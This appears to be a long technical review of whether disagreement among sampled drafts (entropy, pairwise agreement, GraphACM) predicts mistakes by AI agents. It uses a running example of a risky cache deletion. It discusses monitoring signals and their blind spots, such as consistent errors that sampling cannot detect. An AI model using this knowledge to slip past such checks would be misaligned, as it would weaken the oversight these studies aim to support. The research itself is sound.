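Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when all n drafts match and log₂ n when they all differ. It is called semantic entropy when the drafts are grouped by what they mean or do. A variant replaces the number of drafts in each group with the probabilities the model gave them, which requires access to token probabilities.

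Average pairwise agreement is the fraction of all pairs of drafts that match. Ma and colleagues use it to compare repeated runs that reach the same situation, and prove that it is an unbiased estimate of Σ_i q_i², where q_i is the model's true probability of action i. It is unbiased because two independent drafts both choose action i with probability q_i², and averaging over pairs does not change the expected value. It therefore avoids the upward bias of the agreement share. For example, suppose a model chooses to delete half the time and to measure half the time. Three drafts all match in a quarter of cases, which gives a pairwise agreement of 1. In the other cases it is 1/3, so the average is the true value of 0.5.

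The agreement share also ignores how the samples outside the largest group are distributed. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, illustrate this with two cases in which the top answer has 50% of the samples. In the first, a rival answer has 49%. In the second, nine rivals split the other half equally. They propose subtracting the second-largest share from the largest, which gives 0.01 for the first case and about 0.44 for the second, so the second looks more certain. Entropy is 1.1 bits for the first and 2.6 bits for the second, so by that measure the first looks more certain. For an agent, the first case is a choice between two definite plans, while the second has one leading plan and no clear alternative.

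In tests on nine sets of reasoning problems, the best measure of spread depended on the model, but the differences were small. The tests compared the measures by Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where lower is better. For GPT-4, the Brier score was 0.114 with the difference between the top two shares, 0.116 with entropy and 0.119 with the agreement share.

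Their entropy-based consistency score can fall slightly when matching drafts are merged. It divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, then subtracts the result from 1. For the five disk drafts, this gives a consistency of 0.04 by exact text and 0.03 once the deletions are merged. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of drafts instead avoids this problem.

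*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) uses the same entropy formula, but to measure the variety of actions an agent takes in one or more runs. An agent that measures disk use, deletes a cache and then lists the remaining files has high entropy by this measure, even if its drafts agreed at every step.

### Scoring the disk-space drafts

Exact text matching divides the five disk drafts into three groups, with two identical deletions, a third deletion worded differently, and two identical measurements. Two of the ten possible pairs therefore match, one of deletions and one of measurements. Treating all three deletions as the same action leaves two groups and raises the number of matching pairs to four, three of deletions and one of measurements.

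| Rule | Group sizes | Agreement share | Entropy | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 2, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 1.52 bits | 0.2 |
| Deletions merged | 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.4 |
| Tool name only, with one shell tool | 5 | 1.0 | 0 bits | 1.0 |

The same five drafts can show anything from wide disagreement to perfect agreement, depending only on the rule for grouping them. Merging equivalent drafts can make the agent less cautious. For example, an agent that proceeds when the agreement share is at least 0.5 would pause under exact matching but delete the cache under the more sensible grouping.

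None of the scores shows which group is dangerous. If three drafts measured disk use and two deleted the cache, the scores in the middle row would stay the same, because the formulas use only the sizes of the groups, not what the commands do. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent with 17 possible actions, using probabilities taken directly from the model. Entropy describes the shape of the probability distribution but not which action is most likely, and a concentrated distribution does not mean the agent is behaving correctly. The paper therefore interprets entropy together with the most likely action and the probability of each kind of action. A program could similarly report that 60% of the disk drafts delete something, but it would need a separate list of destructive commands.

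Even counting `rm -r` and `rm -rf` as the same action is debatable. The `-f` flag tells `rm` to ignore missing files and never ask for confirmation. Without it, `rm` asks before deleting a write-protected file if someone is running it from a terminal, and on some systems the administrator has set it to ask about every file, which gives a person a chance to stop the deletion. But agents often run commands without a terminal. Plain `rm -r` then usually deletes write-protected files without asking, and it differs from `rm -rf` mainly in reporting an error if the directory doesn't exist.

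The final slash can matter as well. If `/var/cache/app` is a symbolic link (a pointer) to a directory elsewhere, `rm -r /var/cache/app` removes only the link. With the slash, some versions of `rm` follow the link and delete the files in that directory. Whether the two commands are the same action therefore depends on the server, so comparing their text isn't enough.

### Sampled function calls compared with token probabilities

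Drawing and grouping drafts is worthwhile only if it reveals more than a cheaper signal would. Ye and colleagues tested this for single function calls. They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that gives a model a request and descriptions of one or more functions. Their main test combined 1,000 requests:

- 400 with one function available and one call needed
- 200 with several functions to choose from
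- 200 that need several calls
- 200 that need several calls and include functions the model should not use

Another 240 requests came with a function that could not fulfill them, so the right response was to make no call. The researchers kept only the requests where the model made a call anyway, which left between 37 and 215 per model.

The researchers tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. Each model wrote one call at temperature 0, which they checked against the reference answer by syntax-tree matching. They excluded calls that a parser could not read, about 3.4% of the total in the main test, because such calls would never run. For the scores based on disagreement, each model also wrote ten samples at temperature 1.

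The strongest single-sample score in its standard form was the negative log-likelihood of the call written at temperature 0:

U = −Σ_t log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole call. Ye and colleagues also tried a restricted version that counts only the tokens that involve a real choice, such as the function's name or an argument's value, and skips those the format requires. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight models.

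| Score | Samples used | 1,000 answerable requests | With unanswerable requests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood, meaningful tokens only | 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Negative log-likelihood, all tokens | 1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Least likely single token | 1 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, syntax-tree groups | 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement share, syntax-tree groups | 10 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
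| Semantic entropy, exact text | 10 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average entropy per token, no grouping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Length of the call | 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Sampling with syntax-tree grouping did not beat token probabilities. In paired comparisons across the eight models, the median difference favoured the log-likelihood in all ten combinations of tasks that the researchers examined, but was statistically significant only in the two with unanswerable requests. On answerable requests, the two methods seem roughly tied. Drawing ten samples took 3 hours for all the models and tasks, compared with about 40 minutes for the single calls.

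The choice between entropy and agreement share made almost no difference. The grouping method mattered slightly more, since syntax trees raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74. That improvement was fairly consistent across tasks but was statistically significant in only one.

The sampled scores improved with a higher temperature and more samples. On the answerable requests, the AUROC of semantic entropy with syntax-tree groups rose by 0.04 at temperature 1.5, matching the best single-sample score, and fell by 0.05 at temperature 0.5. It rose by 0.03 with thirty samples and fell by 0.03 with five. On the combinations with unanswerable requests, its AUROC stayed below the log-likelihood's at every setting.

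AUROC measures how well a score ranks all calls, but an agent that pauses only occasionally needs a good ranking only among the riskiest ones. Ye and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the achievable reduction in errors each score captured when the agent rejected up to 30% of calls. On the answerable requests, semantic entropy with syntax-tree groups captured 43%, the ordinary log-likelihood 40% and the restricted version 44%. These differences are small and were not tested for significance. The benefit of rejecting calls was clearer, as rejecting the 30% with the worst restricted score raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on requests that needed several calls and included irrelevant functions.

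Sampling probably adds little here because the models gave most tokens such high probabilities. The average token probability was 0.97 for function calls and 0.71 for ordinary-language questions. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups for function calls and 6.4 for questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly added `year=1882` to a request for the value of a Rodin sculpture. It gave slightly lower probabilities to a few tokens, including the mistaken one, but the sampled calls all meant the same thing, so their spread was zero.

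At temperature 1, the log-likelihood of the first call is the log of the probability that a new draft will repeat it token for token. Counting matches among ten drafts estimates that probability much less precisely. Even if it is only 0.95, all ten will match about 60% of the time. Sampling can add information when equivalent calls are worded differently, because grouping them combines the probabilities of the different wordings, while the log-likelihood of one call covers only its own wording.

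Sampling can still be useful for agents despite these results. Ye and colleagues note that the most capable models tend not to disclose token probabilities, whereas anyone who can query a model can compare its drafts. The tested models were small and didn't write out long reasoning before making their calls. A model that does reason first could give its final call a high token probability, yet make a different call if it reasoned again from the start. The benchmark doesn't test this, or multi-step tasks in which one call changes what the agent sees next.

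## How well disagreement predicts failure

An agent can make a correct function call and still fail the task, so disagreement also has to be tested as a predictor of whole-task failure. Most of the evidence comes from repeating complete runs and comparing them afterwards, and disagreement among those runs predicts failure moderately well. The evidence that disagreement over a single action predicts whether the task will fail is much weaker.

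### Ten runs of the same question

Mehta tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two with the relevant facts and eight distractors. The agent averaged about five steps per question. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

Mehta ran each model ten times on each question and counted the distinct sequences of actions. The models were right far more often on "consistent" questions, where the ten runs produced at most two sequences, than on "inconsistent" ones, where they produced four or more.

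| Model | Accuracy | Average number of sequences | Accuracy, consistent questions | Accuracy, inconsistent questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

All four gaps are statistically significant, and they persist under stricter scoring. Mehta counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match cut Claude's accuracy to 43.6%, but every model still did better on consistent questions.

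The AUROC measures how well disagreement predicts that the most common of the ten answers is wrong. Mehta reports the best measure for each model, which was the number of sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the other three. Choosing the measure after seeing the results probably makes the AUROC values slightly too high.

The same AUROC table shows how well the warnings would work in use. For Gemini, warnings issued whenever the runs followed more than four sequences were right 72% of the time and caught 54% of the wrong answers. For Claude, warnings based on answer entropy caught 64% of the wrong answers but were right only 24% of the time. That is little better than warning at random, which would be right about 17% of the time because Claude's most common answer was wrong that often.

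The share of runs that gave the most common answer is also a poor estimate of the probability of being right. It differed from actual accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points for Llama and 15 to 17 points for the other models.

Mehta also ran the models on 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These runs show how much each model varies, but not whether the variation predicts failure, because Mehta has success rates for only ten of the tasks.

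### Controlling for difficulty

Hard questions may cause both disagreement and mistakes. If so, disagreement would add little for someone who already knew which questions were hard. To check this, Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the share of correct runs across all four models, then compared consistent and inconsistent questions of similar difficulty. The table gives the gap in accuracy between them, in percentage points.

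| Questions | Number | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | +17.6 | +32.8 | +26.1 | +45.3 |
| Easy (at least 80% of runs correct) | 132 | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
| Medium (40% to 79%) | 32 | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
| Hard (below 40%) | 36 | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |

Most of the gap disappears among questions of similar difficulty. The remaining figures are rough because some groups are tiny. Llama, for example, was consistent on only six questions of medium difficulty.

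The reversal on hard questions seems to come from the scoring. Even the lenient rule rejected some correct answers, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference was "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta scored answers by the words they shared with the reference, consistent hard questions scored 9 to 16 points higher than inconsistent ones for all four models.

Mehta also calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely the number of sequences tracks accuracy after accounting for difficulty. The correlation was still substantial for Gemini (−0.49), but it was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each), where it accounted for less than 3% of the remaining variation. Mehta found no detectable correlation for Claude (0.01) and attributes this to a ceiling effect, since Claude was both consistent and correct on 68% of the questions.

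The control is imperfect because the difficulty estimate includes the tested model's own results, so it isn't independent of the outcome that disagreement is supposed to predict.

Differences in task difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of two Django issues that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first issue in nine of its ten runs and the second in only one. If a program assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first issue and 0.9 to every run of the second, its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within either issue the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because all ten runs have the same score.

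In a collection of 80,036 coding runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task in its other runs predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.945. AUROC is calculated by comparing failed runs with successful ones, and almost all of these comparisons were between runs of different tasks.

Disagreement among repeated runs also yields only one score per task. That score can help an operator decide whether to give a task to an agent or which tasks a person should review, but it can't distinguish a run that has gone wrong from a successful run of the same task.

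### Why abstaining helped more than voting

Mehta used the recorded runs to simulate two ways of using disagreement. For each question, a program repeatedly drew three of the ten runs. It then either took a vote and returned the most common answer, or returned an answer only if all three runs agreed. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the approximate accuracy of the vote when the three runs did not all agree.

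| Model | One run | Vote of three | All three agree | Coverage | Vote on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Voting added at most two points to accuracy. Even with all ten runs, it added only 4.4 points for Llama and slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy. Mehta attributes the small gains to early wrong actions, such as searching for the wrong person, which misdirect every later step. That explains why a single run fails, but the vote fails only if the other runs go wrong in the same way or scatter among other wrong answers.

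Abstaining when the runs disagree can raise accuracy on the remaining questions even if the agent can't find the right answer to the ones it skips. It does so whenever errors are more common among the skipped questions, as they were for Llama, Claude and GPT-5. However, the agent leaves many questions unanswered, including many it would have got right. Out of every 100 questions, Llama would leave about 46 unanswered, giving up roughly 29 correct answers to avoid 17 wrong ones. Claude would give up about 28 correct answers to avoid 10 wrong ones.

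Gemini's accuracy was almost the same whether its three runs agreed on the answer (73%) or not (about 70%). Mehta attributes this to consistent errors, but by the paper's count these affected 9% of questions for Gemini, the same as for GPT-5 and slightly fewer than for Claude. The number of action sequences predicted failure better for Gemini than for the other models. Gemini's runs probably often reached the same wrong answer by different routes, so comparing actions revealed a problem that comparing answers missed.

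### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Counting distinct sequences is a crude way to compare actions. If one run looks around first and then does exactly what another run did, the two sequences count as different. Comparing the runs step by step doesn't solve this, because the extra action shifts every later action by one step.

GraphACM, the method of Ma and colleagues, compares actions only where different runs reach the same situation:

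1. The agent performs the same task ten times from the same start.
2. A program describes the situation before each action. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, the description covers what the agent sees, where it is, what it holds, which commands are available and which objects it has already moved.
3. The program merges identical situations from different runs into one node of a graph.
4. At each node, it computes the average pairwise agreement of the runs' actions. If a run visits a node more than once, only its last action there counts. A node that only one run reached scores zero.
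5. It combines the node scores into a score for the task.

With n_v for the number of runs that visit node v and S_v for the agreement there, the task score is

S = Σ_v n_v S_v / (total number of actions in all runs),

and the estimated risk of failure is 1 − S.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 168 tasks in AppWorld and 200 tasks in WebShop. In AppWorld, an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, and in WebShop, it has to find and buy a product. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-5.4-mini, all at temperature 1.0 without hidden reasoning. They counted a task as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

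| Measure | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphACM, names and arguments | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
| GraphACM, names only | 0.879 | 0.837 | 0.667 | 0.794 |
| Agreement of arguments, step by step | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Number of distinct sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |

The step-by-step comparison of arguments was the best of the six other consistency measures, whose overall AUROCs ranged from 0.632 to 0.729. Verbalized confidence reached 0.769, but it was close to chance in Mehta's tests. Mehta's measure, the number of distinct sequences, did no better than chance on AppWorld, probably because almost every run produced a different sequence, so the count was close to ten whether the task succeeded or failed.

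Including the arguments helped most in ALFWorld, where `go to` made up 41% to 60% of the steps and only the argument gives the destination. In AppWorld, the models used 173 to 227 different functions, so the function name alone distinguished most operations. Requiring every argument to match may have counted calls as different when they differed only in minor details.

On WebShop, even the full method reached only 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the runs are short and follow a fixed pattern. The agent searches, clicks on a product, selects its options and buys it, and it can follow these steps consistently while buying the wrong product. Disagreement may predict failure just as poorly for other agents with a fixed routine, such as filling in a standard form.

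The high ALFWorld figure may partly reflect loops. The formula counts each run once at each node it visits, but the denominator includes every action. Ten identical runs that each spent 50 steps cycling through the same ten situations would agree everywhere and still score only 0.2. Failed ALFWorld tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average, compared with 15 to 23 for successful ones, so many failed runs may have revisited the same places. A program could detect such loops in a single run. The comparison didn't include run length as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.930 comes from disagreement. Length also affects Mehta's results, because longer runs have more chances to diverge. The correlation between the average number of steps and the number of distinct sequences was 0.50 to 0.74, depending on the model.

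### Harmless disagreement

One of the ALFWorld tasks was to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in all ten runs, but five began with `look` and five went straight to the first countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 matched, so the agreement at that first node was 0.44, and the entropy was 1 bit. The runs disagreed less over the next few actions, and from the second countertop on, all ten did the same thing.

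An agent that paused whenever its first drafts were evenly split would probably have paused on this task, without any benefit. The disagreement was harmless because the agent could take either option and still take the other afterwards. Looking around changes nothing, and an agent that walks to the wrong countertop can walk to another.

In the disk clean-up, disagreement over whether to run `du` or `df` first would be just as harmless, because either order works. A developer could therefore ignore disagreement when every draft only reads information, but would then miss cases where the agent is about to look in the wrong place.

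Disagreement can even be a good sign, because an inconsistent model may still find the right answer with more attempts, provided that someone can recognise it. On Mehta's hard questions, at least one run found the right answer in 27 of the 69 cases where a model's runs were inconsistent. In the 61 consistent cases, the model's most common answer was right only 9 times.

False alarms can also do damage if they change what the agent does next. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) tested several ways of steering an agent on AppWorld. Intervening at a random step of a run that had succeeded lowered the score with every method, by an average of up to 0.14 for a Gemma model and 0.32 for a Qwen model. In the same study, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty measures over completed runs detected failures with an AUROC of at most 0.73, so it would have flagged many successful runs too.

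### Predicting the outcome from a single step

Mehta's most relevant result for an agent that is about to act is that agreement on the second action barely predicted the final outcome. On 100 of the questions, its AUROC was 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama. Even the 0.60 may be due to chance, because the standard error is about 0.08 if Claude's most common answer was wrong on about 17 of these questions, in line with its overall accuracy. Comparing completed runs gave 0.62 to 0.78, but this can only be done after the agent has acted.

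The result may depend on how Mehta matched the actions. In a separate count over all 200 questions, Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half. Its accuracy was 71.7% on those questions and 85.8% on the rest, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. The two analyses apparently define disagreement differently. In the separate count, Claude's runs had diverged by the second step on at most 6% of questions. But in the other analysis, their average pairwise agreement at that step was 0.74, which requires disagreement on at least 26% of the questions analysed. One analysis may have compared search terms as well as tool names, while the other compared only tool names.

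Late signals also predicted failure better than early ones in much longer tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult research questions with up to 80 searches and page visits, running each task eight times. For two of the five models, they compared the eight final answers to each task, and semantic entropy based on group sizes predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. They also tracked signals from within single runs, such as token probabilities and stated confidence. Halfway through the runs, none of these signals had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

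Li and colleagues explain this by "path switching", in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent may be very unsure about a search it is about to abandon, but that uncertainty has little bearing on its final answer. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. The pattern held when Li and colleagues compared only tasks of similar difficulty. They didn't resample individual steps, but the explanation should apply to draft actions too, because five drafts can propose five different searches and the agent may later drop whichever one it tries.

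Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well early warnings predict failure by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. The AUROC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.55, whether the warnings came from the agent's recorded behaviour, published monitoring systems or the model's internal activations. It improved as runs went on, rising from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten among 63,657 coding runs that lasted at least ten turns. None of these methods samples several drafts of a step, so the study doesn't test step-level sampling, but its results suggest that the first few steps of a run reveal little about its outcome.

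Prediction was also harder for better models. Across 17 models in the same study, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Among Mehta's four models, AUROC was also highest for the least accurate model and lowest for the most accurate. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and models differ in more than ability. Still, a signal that works on a small model may be much weaker on the models that companies now deploy as agents.

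Two studies sampled several actions before executing one. In Sethi's household simulation, steps at which at least 80% of the drafts matched were disproportionately common in tasks that later succeeded, and steps with less than 40% agreement came mainly from tasks that failed. Sethi reports no AUROC and does not control for difficulty. Ye and colleagues' function-calling tests had an AUROC of about 0.74, but for predicting whether a particular call was correct, not whether the whole task succeeded.

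A check before execution needs to predict whether the next step is a mistake, which is different from predicting whether the whole task will fail. An agent can recover from a wrong search and still complete its task, or make a correct deletion and fail later for an unrelated reason. In both cases, a score that judged the step correctly would look wrong when compared with the final result. The near-chance results for early steps therefore don't show whether disagreement can warn an administrator that a particular `rm` command is a mistake.

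The function-calling tests address whether disagreement predicts failure, but only for small models making isolated calls. A more direct test would save the agent's prompt before each consequential action, sample several drafts of the action from it, and have people judge whether the action the agent took was right. Comparing right and wrong actions from different runs of the same task would then show whether disagreement predicts errors beyond what the task's difficulty explains. No published study appears to have done this.

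## When the drafts agree on the wrong action

Comparing drafts can reveal a mistake only if some of the drafts avoid it. Suppose that at some step a model writes the same wrong action 90% of the time. Three independent drafts will all contain that action with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and an agent that acts when all three agree will execute it. With ten drafts, an agent that requires at least 80% of them to agree will execute the wrong action 93% of the time. The numbers are the same for a model that writes the right action 90% of the time, so an agent cannot use the drafts alone to distinguish the two cases.

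### What all the drafts have in common

Drafts from one model come from the same weights and the same prompt. Random sampling changes which tokens the model picks, but not what it learned in training or what the prompt leaves out. In the disk clean-up, the prompt doesn't mention the finished reports in `/var/cache/reports`. Some drafts may measure disk use first and others may not, but the model will probably treat the files as expendable in all of them.

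More drafts therefore help only up to a point. Suppose an agent faces 100 steps with two possible actions at each. At 80 steps the model writes the right action 90% of the time, at 10 it writes the wrong action 90% of the time, and at the last 10 it is evenly split. If the agent acts on a single draft, 22% of its actions are wrong on average. If it acts only when three drafts agree, about 13% of the actions it takes are wrong. With hundreds of drafts it could recognise all the evenly split steps and skip them, but it would still be wrong at 10 of the remaining 90, or 11%.

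Mehta's repeated runs show a similar limit. Requiring five GPT-5 runs to agree instead of three raised accuracy only from 88.1% to 90.2% and lowered coverage from 55% to 48%.

### How many of an agent's errors are consistent

Mehta counted a model as consistently wrong on a question if its ten runs followed at most two action sequences and their most common answer was wrong. Each of the four models was consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the 200 questions. By Mehta's figures, these cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

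| Model | Questions with consistent runs | Consistently wrong | Wrong in total | Consistent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 155 | 20 | 33 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 141 | 18 | 39 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 122 | 18 | about 57 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 11 | 44 | 25% |

Llama's agreement was no more trustworthy than Claude's. When its runs were consistent, they were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 13% for Claude. Only a small share of Llama's errors came from consistent runs because it was consistent on far fewer questions. An operator who replaced Llama with Claude would get fewer errors overall, 33 instead of 44, but nearly twice as many errors that disagreement could not reveal.

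The counts are somewhat too high. Of the 67 consistently wrong cases, 52 were on hard questions, and Mehta estimates that about 30% of those answers were correct but worded differently from the reference. Excluding those correct answers would lower the rate across all four models from 8.4% to about 6.4%. The definition compares action sequences over whole runs, so these figures don't measure how often several drafts of a single step would agree on a mistake.

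### Consistent errors in larger models

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of consistent errors in answers to factual questions. A model answers once at temperature 0 and then 15 more times at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong, the error is consistent only if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. An error that the model repeats in 90% of samples would pass this test only about a fifth of the time, so the definition mostly captures errors that the model almost always repeats.

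Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of all mistakes. The researchers leave the cause open, but suggest that the models may have absorbed common misconceptions from their training data or picked up biases during supervised training.

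They then tested four families of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One test set combined correct answers with only consistent errors, and the other combined correct answers with only inconsistent errors. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
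| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.81 | 0.91 |

On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy was the best of the three methods that need no training, but on consistent errors it was no better than guessing. The second result is almost true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples all agreed. These errors have a spread close to zero, so any correct answer with some variation in its samples looks riskier. The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that they fail. Average token probability, which doesn't require sampling several answers, was also close to guessing on consistent errors.

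The probe is a small neural network that the researchers trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe did best, but its average AUROC on consistent errors fell to 0.75 when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. It also needs access to the activations, which developers of closed models do not usually provide.

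### Perfect consistency on matters of judgment

A model may give the same reading every time even when the question calls for judgment. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) studied the rules for an AI agent that handles credit. A fixed check, such as comparing two dates, can settle some of the conditions in such rules. Other conditions need interpretation, such as whether the agent gave a customer restructuring advice.

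Rhodes tested whether repeated sampling could distinguish conditions that need judgment from those that a fixed check can settle. For each condition, a model read the relevant facts from 12 synthetic records of agent activity, five times per record at temperature 1.0. Its readings did not vary more for the conditions that needed judgment, although they should have if the model were less sure about them. Five of those seven conditions had perfect self-consistency, as did nine of the 13 that a fixed check could settle. The AUROC for separating the two kinds was between 0.42 and 0.48, however Rhodes combined the scores.

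Twenty conditions is a very small sample, and it was not random. Rhodes also warns that requiring the model to fill in a rigid data format may have made its output nearly deterministic at any temperature. In that case, the test could not have detected any uncertainty. The test also measured only whether the readings repeated, not whether they were right. The result is a further reason not to take repetition as evidence of knowledge, but it does not show how often repeated judgments are wrong.

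### Whether post-training weakens the signal

Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, may make the model's drafts more likely to repeat one another. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation then makes it more likely to write responses that a person or another model preferred, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well. Several studies find that models produce less varied text after post-training, but they trace the loss to different stages.

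Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every training stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 kinds of task and used embeddings to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

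| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before answering, lost most of its variety in fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix and lost more in preference optimisation. But its developers started its fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think model, so the smaller loss at that stage is a partial recovery. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all its variety, but its variants solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%.

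Reinforcement learning restored a little variety in Think and removed some in Instruct. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a loss of variety. The model's internal representations of different texts tend to be similar, so rewarding a token in one context also makes it more likely in others. Because the rewarded responses come from the model itself, training also strengthens whatever it already tends to write. In Tomihari's experiments, entropy fell during reinforcement learning.

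The two results may be compatible because Tomihari measured the spread of token probabilities, while Karouzos and colleagues compared the meaning of finished answers. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning also made the wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, even where the range of meanings widened slightly.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that the narrowing is worse in larger models. They asked Qwen and Llama models to write stories and measured the entropy of features such as the location and the main character's name. Larger models told more varied stories than smaller ones before post-training, but less varied ones after it. Asking for several different stories in one response helped but didn't close the gap. Similarly, consistent errors persist in larger models, but Tan and colleagues tested only post-trained models,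 so their results can't show that post-training was the cause.

A model can lose variety without disagreement becoming a worse warning, because replacing scattered wrong answers with the right one also makes its outputs less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated this improvement from other narrowing by measuring how much of the narrowing remained among correct outputs alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so most of the lost variety had come from errors. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained.

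The danger for a warning system is that the remaining errors become more uniform. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking a majority vote over 16 answers lowered accuracy for every Olmo 3 model tested, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the models converging on the misconception. The original model had the same problem, so post-training did not create it. They also didn't measure how well disagreement predicted errors before and after each stage, so they can't show whether post-training weakens the signal.

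### Variety in actions

Drafts with different wording can propose the same action. Five drafts might explain in different words why the disk is full and all end in the same `rm` command. Two nearly identical explanations can also end in different commands. A study of stories or mathematics answers is therefore weak evidence of how many different actions an agent would propose.

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare measured actions directly in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024). Their agent repeatedly chose between two buttons that gave random numbers of points, aiming for the highest total. At each step, the researchers sampled 25 responses from Mixtral-8x7B and recorded which button each one chose. The responses quickly converged on one button. When the buttons gave 99 and 101 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the agent often settled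 on the worse one after a few tries. It usually settled on one even when both had the same average.

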